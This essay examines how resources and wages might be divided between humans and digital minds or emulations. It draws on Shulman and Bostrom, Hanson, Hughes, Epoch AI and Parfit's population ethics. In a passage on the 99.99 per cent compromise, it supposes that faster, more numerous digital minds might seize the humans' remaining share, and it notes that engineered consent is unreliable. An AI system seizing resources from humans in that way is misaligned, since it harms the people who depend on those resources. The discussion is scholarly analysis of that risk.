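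Even if humans and emulations have equal status, humans' greater needs could justify paying an emulation less, but not nothing. States also help their own citizens before poorer foreigners, but this would not justify excluding all digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital administrators, advisers and factory workers may belong to a society more fully than human strangers abroad. A promise made before digital minds arrived could justify paying existing humans first, but not humans born later. Some theories base fair shares on bargaining power, which favours humans only while they are stronger.

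### The 99.99 per cent compromise

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that does not depend on humans mattering more than digital minds. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds that gain far more well-being from them, and giving digital minds 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, the split is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make possible wealth many orders of magnitude greater than today's. By agreeing to the split, each side would give up little and avoid the risk of getting nothing.

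The 90 per cent estimate depends entirely on that future wealth. If the split took effect today, a person living on $10,000 a year would have $1 a year. Total wealth must grow 10,000-fold before 0.01 per cent of it equals what humans have now. That would take about three centuries at 3 per cent a year, or just over 13 years if wealth doubled annually. Until then, humans would need a larger share to keep what they have now.

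In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman suggest other minimums for humans. The one they find easiest to defend is that everyone should have a fantastically good life. They also suggest that everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and that present-day humanity should control a significant fraction of all resources, for example 10 per cent. A quadrillionth each for 8.2 billion people comes to about 0.0008 per cent in total, some 12,000 times less than 10 per cent. Because the suggested minimums differ so much, the 0.01 per cent figure is best taken as an illustration.

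Reserving a separate share of resources for humans stops copies from diluting human incomes, but it guarantees nothing to an individual digital mind. If copying continued without limit, digital minds could together hold 99.99 per cent of all resources while each lived at subsistence.

Shulman and Bostrom think such an agreement would be hard to maintain, because digital minds could greatly outnumber humans and think faster, and they might decide to take the last 0.01 per cent. Bostrom and Shulman add that if wars, revolutions and expropriations come as often in digital time as they have in human history, a human would have to live through an implausible number of them. If there were one such upheaval a century and digital society moved a thousand times faster, there would be one about every five weeks, or 800 in an 80-year life. For humans to have even odds of keeping their share through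 all 800, their chance of losing it in each could be no more than about 1 in 1,150.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of well-off digital minds who want to keep the agreement and will design their successors to want the same. They compare the cost of supporting humans with what societies already spend on the elderly, the disabled and the British royal family. But they ask whether it is wrong to engineer a mind's preferences so that it consents, since many people would object to parents who genetically engineered their children's values. In the later paper, they say that designing an AI's motives is not wrong in general, but warn that engineered consent is unreliable protection.

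### Who counts as poor

In a 2006 exchange, published in 2007, Hanson and Hughes argued about redistribution in a society of uploads. Hughes favoured a basic income guarantee and feared that cheap electronic workers would destroy the value of human labour. Hanson had suggested in his 1994 paper that politicians could tax uploads and give the money to people who lost out. He added that if each copy were counted separately, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

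Hughes replied that money should go from rich to poor, "regardless of their number or instantiation". Hanson asked him who the poor were, since the answer depends on how one counts. An invented example shows three possible answers.

| | Yearly income of each | Income of all its copies together | Income compared with subsistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human who needs $5,000 to live | $4,000 | $4,000 | 0.8 times |
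| One of 10,000 copies, each needing $1 | $2 | $20,000 | 2 times |
| An upload with no copies, needing $1 | $50 | $50 | 50 times |

The copy is poorest by individual income, the uncopied upload by the income of its family of copies, and the human by need. The state could bring the human up to subsistence by taking $1 from each of 1,000 copies. Each copy would be left with just enough to live on, and the money would go to someone with 2,000 times its income.

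Hughes admitted he had no solution for families of copies, and suggested a legislature with one chamber based on personalities and another based on bodies. Hanson leaned towards counting copies separately, because he expected them to diverge quickly. He also thought humans' greater needs should count, but much less if they refused to upload when uploading would make them cheaper to support. Hughes accepted something similar for people who refuse a cure for a disability, though he worried about treating everyone who stays biological as undeserving.

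Need is the best measure for a guaranteed minimum, because a mind that cannot pay for its own power gains nothing from its copies' income unless they share it. Hanson's condition about uploading is harder to accept, because someone who believes that it would kill him and create a replacement has not, in any ordinary sense, chosen to be expensive to support.

Hughes also suggested giving everyone in the world shares in mutual funds, so that people who lost their wages would own part of the growing economy. New copies would not reduce the number of shares each person held. But someone who sold the shares, or was born after the state gave them out, might have only wages as income.

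### Wages after the guarantee ends

Malthus conceded that abolishing relief would not be enough alone. In countries such as Ireland and Spain, where he thought people had children without regard to the consequences, he believed the poor would be miserable with or without poor laws. He was relying on workers to marry later once they had to support their own families, because later marriage would keep down the supply of labour.

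A creator of digital minds has no such reason to stop while another copy is profitable. Suppose a copy costs 1,000 units a year, including its hardware, and can do a job that currently pays 20,000. Even without public support, creators gain by making more copies until competition brings the wage close to 1,000. The state's fund is safe because it owes the copies nothing, but a human who needs 5,000 units a year to live must compete for the same job at a wage of about 1,000.

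## Accepting subsistence for most minds

A copy may be able to live on a wage too low for any human to survive on. If a society neither limits copying nor pays for it, competition could keep the wages of nearly all working minds at about that level. Robin Hanson expects this outcome and defends it.

### The contract lawyer

In his 1994 paper, Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and does not care whether there are more minds like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her belongings, and the copy would start with nothing. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough for its life to be worth living. She might agree even if the copy had to take out a loan for its own hardware and repay it from its wages. As long as lawyers earn more than the minimum she thinks a copy needs for a life worth living, she has no reason to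 refuse the next offer.

Suppose clients spend a total of 20 million units a year on contract lawyers, whatever each lawyer charges, and 1,000 lawyers earn 20,000 each. Three of them, Ann, Beth and Carol, are uploads, and a copy of any of them costs 1,000 a year to run. Ann would agree to be copied only if each copy earned at least 15,000, while Beth would accept 6,000 and Carol 1,500. Ann stops agreeing to new copies when 1,333 lawyers share the work, and Beth stops at 3,333. Carol continues until about 13,300 lawyers earn 1,500 each. By then, human lawyers who need 5,000 have left the trade, and nearly everyone still in it is a copy of Carol.

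Carol alone can bring the wage down this far only if her copies compete with one another, since they could all earn more by agreeing to limit their numbers. Hanson therefore assumes a few willing uploads, enough that they cannot conspire to keep wages high. Changing trades would not help the displaced lawyers for long, because a copy could borrow to train for any job that paid more than its minimum. Hanson thinks janitors would be safe for longer than programmers, since early uploads would lack ordinary bodies.

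### Selection for hard lives

Few people today would want their copies to live at subsistence, so copying might stop while wages were still comfortable. Hanson calls this a values limit. He expects selection to push the population past it, until wages only just cover a worker's upkeep. Carol's copies multiply because she accepts a life that Ann would refuse. Lenders would speed up this selection by looking for people like Carol, whose copies would be the most likely to repay their loans.

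Hanson does not expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because in the long run selection favours families that get the highest return on whatever they spend, including what they spend on leisure. A family that made copies just because it liked having them would be numerous for a while, then fall behind as its money ran out. Holidays would survive only if they made workers more productive.

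Hanson also expects a more relaxed attitude to death to spread among uploads. Suppose a new copy has a one-in-ten chance of earning back twenty times its cost, and otherwise runs out of money and loses its hardware. An upload who dreads that ending won't make the copy. One who thinks it no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much will, and on average she doubles her investment.

*The Age of Em*, his 2016 book, describes most emulations as temporary copies, deleted after a short task. Many last only a few hours before they end or retire, he says in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, and most are copies of a few hundred of the best human workers. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* explains that human productivity varies greatly with tiredness and boredom, so an employer could save a mind at its most alert and start a fresh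 copy from that state for each short job. This works best with minds that do not object to being deleted.

### Wages after full automation

The lawyers' wage falls in a single trade. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, models an entire economy in which machines can do any human job. While machine workers are too expensive to be worth building, ordinary computers make people more productive, and wages rise with output. Once machine workers are worth building, a human can earn no more than it costs to use one. That cost consists of the interest on the machine's price and the value it loses as newer machines become cheaper. If *P* is the price, *i* the interest rate and *d* the rate at which the price falls, the wage is

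*w* = (*i* + *d*)*P*.

Suppose a machine that can do a lawyer's work costs 10,000 units, the interest rate is 15 per cent, and the machine's price halves every two years, a continuous decline of about 35 per cent a year. The wage is then about 5,000, just enough for a human to live on. Two years later the machine costs 5,000 and the wage is 2,500. Meanwhile, on assumptions that Hanson calls conservative, output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

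The model assumes that firms can build machine workers instantly and that computer prices keep falling. An important exception is that some customers may want a human to serve them, perhaps for the status. If people kept spending a fixed share of their income on services that only humans could provide, human wages would rise along with output.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on falling computer prices. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task. Duplicating the whole Earth would double both the number of workers and their output, so wages would stay the same. But firms can duplicate workers and equipment, and they can't duplicate land.

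How fast wages fall depends on how important land is to production. Suppose land accounts for a fifth of production, so that doubling everything except land raises output by 74 per cent. Each doubling then reduces the wage by 13 per cent, and after 22 doublings a wage of 20,000 has fallen below 1,000. Better technology could prevent this, but only if it raised productivity by 15 per cent every time the workforce doubled, or 18 per cent a year if the workforce doubled every ten months.

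According to an Epoch AI article, innovation by AGI might well keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Even 1 per cent growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The article's guess is a one in three chance that human wages fall below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125. These figures allow for customers who prefer human workers and for laws that protect those workers.

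Some economists reply that humans will always have work, because even a worker who is worse at every task can gain by specialising and trading. Epoch AI accepts the principle but points out that it doesn't guarantee any particular wage, so a person could have a job and still not earn enough to buy food.

### Copies, owners and people with nothing

Copies in such an economy would earn roughly what they cost, including repayments on the loans that paid for their hardware. Those repayments would go to the lenders, which is one reason Hanson expects humans to become rich while wages collapse. A human with diversified savings would lose a salary but gain more from their investments. In his growth model, the incomes of humans who kept a constant share of all capital would rise about ninetyfold in ten years.

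Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, likewise predict that full automation would make most people much better off even as wages collapsed, because people also have income from investments and other sources. They wrote this for the blog of Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automation. *Superintelligence 18* questions Bostrom's picture of very poor humans living off their savings, arguing that people with some capital should do well unless others take it or their own numbers grow enormously. Such population growth would be Hardin's problem within human families.

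A human who owned nothing would get no share of these gains. If ten people in a hundred owned all the capital, the average income could rise ninetyfold while the other ninety went hungry. In earlier Malthusian economies, when wages fell below subsistence, deaths made labour scarce and wages eventually recovered. Epoch AI points out that wages would not recover this way once machines could replace the missing workers. They would settle at the cost of keeping a machine running, and humans without capital would depend on relatives, charity or the state. Hanson suggests that people trade part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds before the change comes. This would protect people who foresaw the change and had wages worth selling, but it could leave out people born later, as could Hughes's plan to give everyone such shares.

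### Poor minds and unhappy minds

Hanson begins his defence of copies' lives by pointing out that most humans who ever lived were poor. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, he argues that poor emulations would have to work long hours but need never feel pain, hunger, cold or sickness, and would live in surroundings we would consider luxurious.

The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports surveys in which people living in poverty did not share others' romantic view of it. But many of them lack food or medicine, so their answers do not show that an emulation free of hunger and illness would be miserable.

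Hanson also argues that an upload who accepts many poorer copies instead of one richer self must prefer it that way, just as parents prefer children to the leisure they could have had without them. But the original makes this choice for the copies who will do the work. Selection would also favour minds that agreed to copying for any reason, including loyalty to an employer or indifference. One commenter on *Superintelligence 18* notes that egoists who did not identify with their copies would consent with hardly any assurance about what would happen to those copies.

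Income may be a very poor guide to how a designed mind feels. Bostrom (2017), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, points out that engineers could adjust an emulation's mood with digital drugs or surgery. In an unregulated economy, the owners of capital would choose whichever mood made their workers most productive. If that were joyful eagerness, life at subsistence could be close to paradise, since virtual palaces and beaches would cost little. But an anxious determination to avoid mistakes might work better. Bostrom imagines running uphill on a treadmill, gasping for air, with the next break 49 years away and due at the moment of death.

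He does not predict either outcome. Surveys find that most humans call themselves quite happy or very happy, but he doubts that this is much of a guide to how emulations would feel. Cheerfulness may have spread among our ancestors because it showed others that a person was healthy and well regarded, and an emulation's employer might have no use for such a signal.

A small difference in productivity could decide which kind of mind becomes more common. Suppose two families of copies start at the same size, but one enjoys its work and is therefore 1 per cent less productive, so it can afford 1 per cent fewer copies in each round of copying. After about 460 rounds, which would take less than thirteen years at ten days a round, it would be a hundredth the size of the other. If joy instead made workers 1 per cent more productive, the joyless family would shrink relative to the other.

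Competition might eliminate consciousness as well as joy. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom argued that evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent organisation while eliminating every kind of being we care about. In the excerpt from *Superintelligence*, he adds that artificial workers might have motivation systems with nothing like pleasure or pain, and might not be conscious. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), quotes Bostrom's description of the result as "A Disneyland with no children". Alexander expects competition among minds that can edit themselves to strip away love, family, art and hobbies, because none of these is directly the most productive use of a mind.

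Hanson agrees with much of this. He expects selection to eliminate "frills", and he thinks raising new children would seldom be worth the cost once adults could be copied. He and Alexander disagree mainly over how much of human life counts as a frill. Friendship may be more likely to survive than Alexander allows, since *The Age of Em* predicts that employers will usually copy whole teams together, and people who like one another may work better. However, Hanson wrote about emulations whose psychology remained mostly human, and he said in 1994 that it was hard to predict anything once engineers could substantially redesign minds.

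### More lives or better lives

Even if copies at subsistence had lives worth living, someone might prefer fewer, better lives. Suppose a life at welfare 0 is neither good nor bad for whoever lives it, and a life at welfare 1 is barely worth living. Suppose also that a society could have either 10 billion lives at welfare 100 or 10 trillion at welfare 1.

| | 10 billion lives at 100 | 10 trillion lives at 1 |
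|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Average welfare | 100 | 1 |
| Total, counting each life's welfare as the amount above or below 2 | 980 billion | −10 trillion |
| The same, but counting lives between 0 and 2 as nothing | 980 billion | 0 |

On the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare, the larger population is ten times as good. On the average view, it is a hundredth as good. On a critical-level view, an extra life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds a set level above zero, here 2. The larger population is then very bad if lives below that level make the world worse, and has no value if they add nothing.

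This implication of the total view is an example of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. His 1984 statement of it, quoted in Ryberg's *Repugnant Conclusion* (2019), is that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population with lives "barely worth living" would be better, other things being equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* traces this to the principle that the best outcome is the one with the most of whatever makes life worth living. Under that principle, enough extra people can make up for any loss in quality of life.

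Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. *Population Ethics*, an introductory article, gives several reasons why it may seem worse than it is. People are bad at imagining very large numbers, and they may forget that someone whose life is barely worth living has reason to be glad of it. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, replies that we need not picture trillions of people to understand the belief that no number of them would be enough.

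Another argument for the conclusion does not assume the total view. It starts with 10 billion people at welfare level 100. Adding another 10 billion at 90, without harming anybody, does not seem to make things worse. Bringing everyone to 96 then raises both the total and the average and removes the inequality. The result seems better than the starting point, although it differs only in having twice as many people, with slightly worse lives. After 113 rounds in the same proportions, everyone's welfare is below 1.

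The rival views also have troubling implications. On the average view, if one person were in agony, adding a million people in very slightly milder agony would improve the world. On the critical-level view in the third row of the table, 10 trillion lives at 1 are worse than 10 billion lives at −900, because the first group scores −10 trillion and the second about −9 trillion. It would therefore be better to create billions of people in terrible suffering than trillions whose lives were worth living. Parfit says he cannot see how such a view could be true. Counting lives between 0 and 2 as nothing avoids this result, but then it would not matter whether their welfare was close to 2 or barely above 0.

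Parfit's own answer is that a large number of excellent lives is better than any number of much poorer ones, even though each poorer life adds some value. Critics object that one can get from excellent to poor lives by tiny steps, and no single step seems large enough that more lives couldn't make up for the loss in quality. He replies that many such comparisons are imprecise. A doctor's life may be neither better nor worse than a fairly successful writer's, and also neither better nor worse than a slightly more successful writer's, even though the second writer has a better life than the first. Likewise, in a series of worlds with more and more people living slightly poorer lives, each world might be no better than the one before, and the last might be far worse than the first. He admits that this is hard to believe of the smallest steps, but finds the repugnant conclusion harder to believe.

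Someone can accept the repugnant conclusion without having to endorse unlimited copying, because a society with limited resources cannot choose its population and its income per mind separately. Suppose the society has an income of 8 million units a year, subsistence costs 1,000 units per mind, and a mind's welfare is 0 at subsistence and rises by 1 each time its income doubles.

| Minds | Income of each | Welfare of each | Total welfare | Total if every mind's welfare were 2 higher |
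|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 16,000 |

On the original figures, total welfare is highest with about 2,900 minds, each earning 2.7 times subsistence. Free copying would continue until there were 8,000 minds and total welfare was zero, so a supporter of the total view would want to limit copying. But if engineers could raise every mind's welfare by 2 at any income, total welfare would be highest at subsistence. The total view supports Hanson's future only if minds are fairly happy when they can barely pay for their own power.

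Parfit also distinguishes several kinds of life that people in the larger population might lead, some of which resemble lives that Hanson or Bostrom describes. For example, a copy might work happily for one hour and then end. Parfit thinks such a life would be too short to be good, but he finds a world of such lives significantly less repugnant because it would still contain some of the best things in life. He is most concerned about lives with nothing bad in them and almost nothing good. Competition would produce lives like these if it removed love and art but left a faint contentment.

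### Paying a floor at subsistence

A society that accepted all this might still promise every member the 1,000 units a year that keep a digital mind running. A human who needed 5,000 would die on that amount, so the society would have to pay according to need to keep humans alive.

Even the lower floor would be hard to fund. Suppose 1,000 digital minds each earn exactly the 1,000 units they need to subsist, and one of them loses its job. The other 999 could support it only by giving up about one unit each, which would put all of them below subsistence. The money would have to come from profits or from rent on land and hardware, and new minds that could not support themselves could use up that money too.

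Any shock would also leave some minds unable to pay for their power. If the power supply fell by a tenth and the population had been using all of it, the society would have to switch off one mind in ten or run them all more slowly. This need not be as deadly as a famine. Hanson expects uploads to keep backups, so a mind that stopped during a shortage could start again afterwards if someone paid to store and run it. But when the power came back, an employer might earn more from a fresh copy of a better worker, and the stored minds could stay switched off indefinitely.

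A reserve of unused power would protect minds living at subsistence. But each creator could profit by using it to run one more copy, so the society could keep the reserve only by limiting copying, which it had hoped to avoid. Bostrom thinks it would be very valuable if somebody could intervene in such a world if it turned out badly, and if minds whose lives had become worse than not existing could choose to end them. But anyone who intervened late could reduce the population only by switching minds off.
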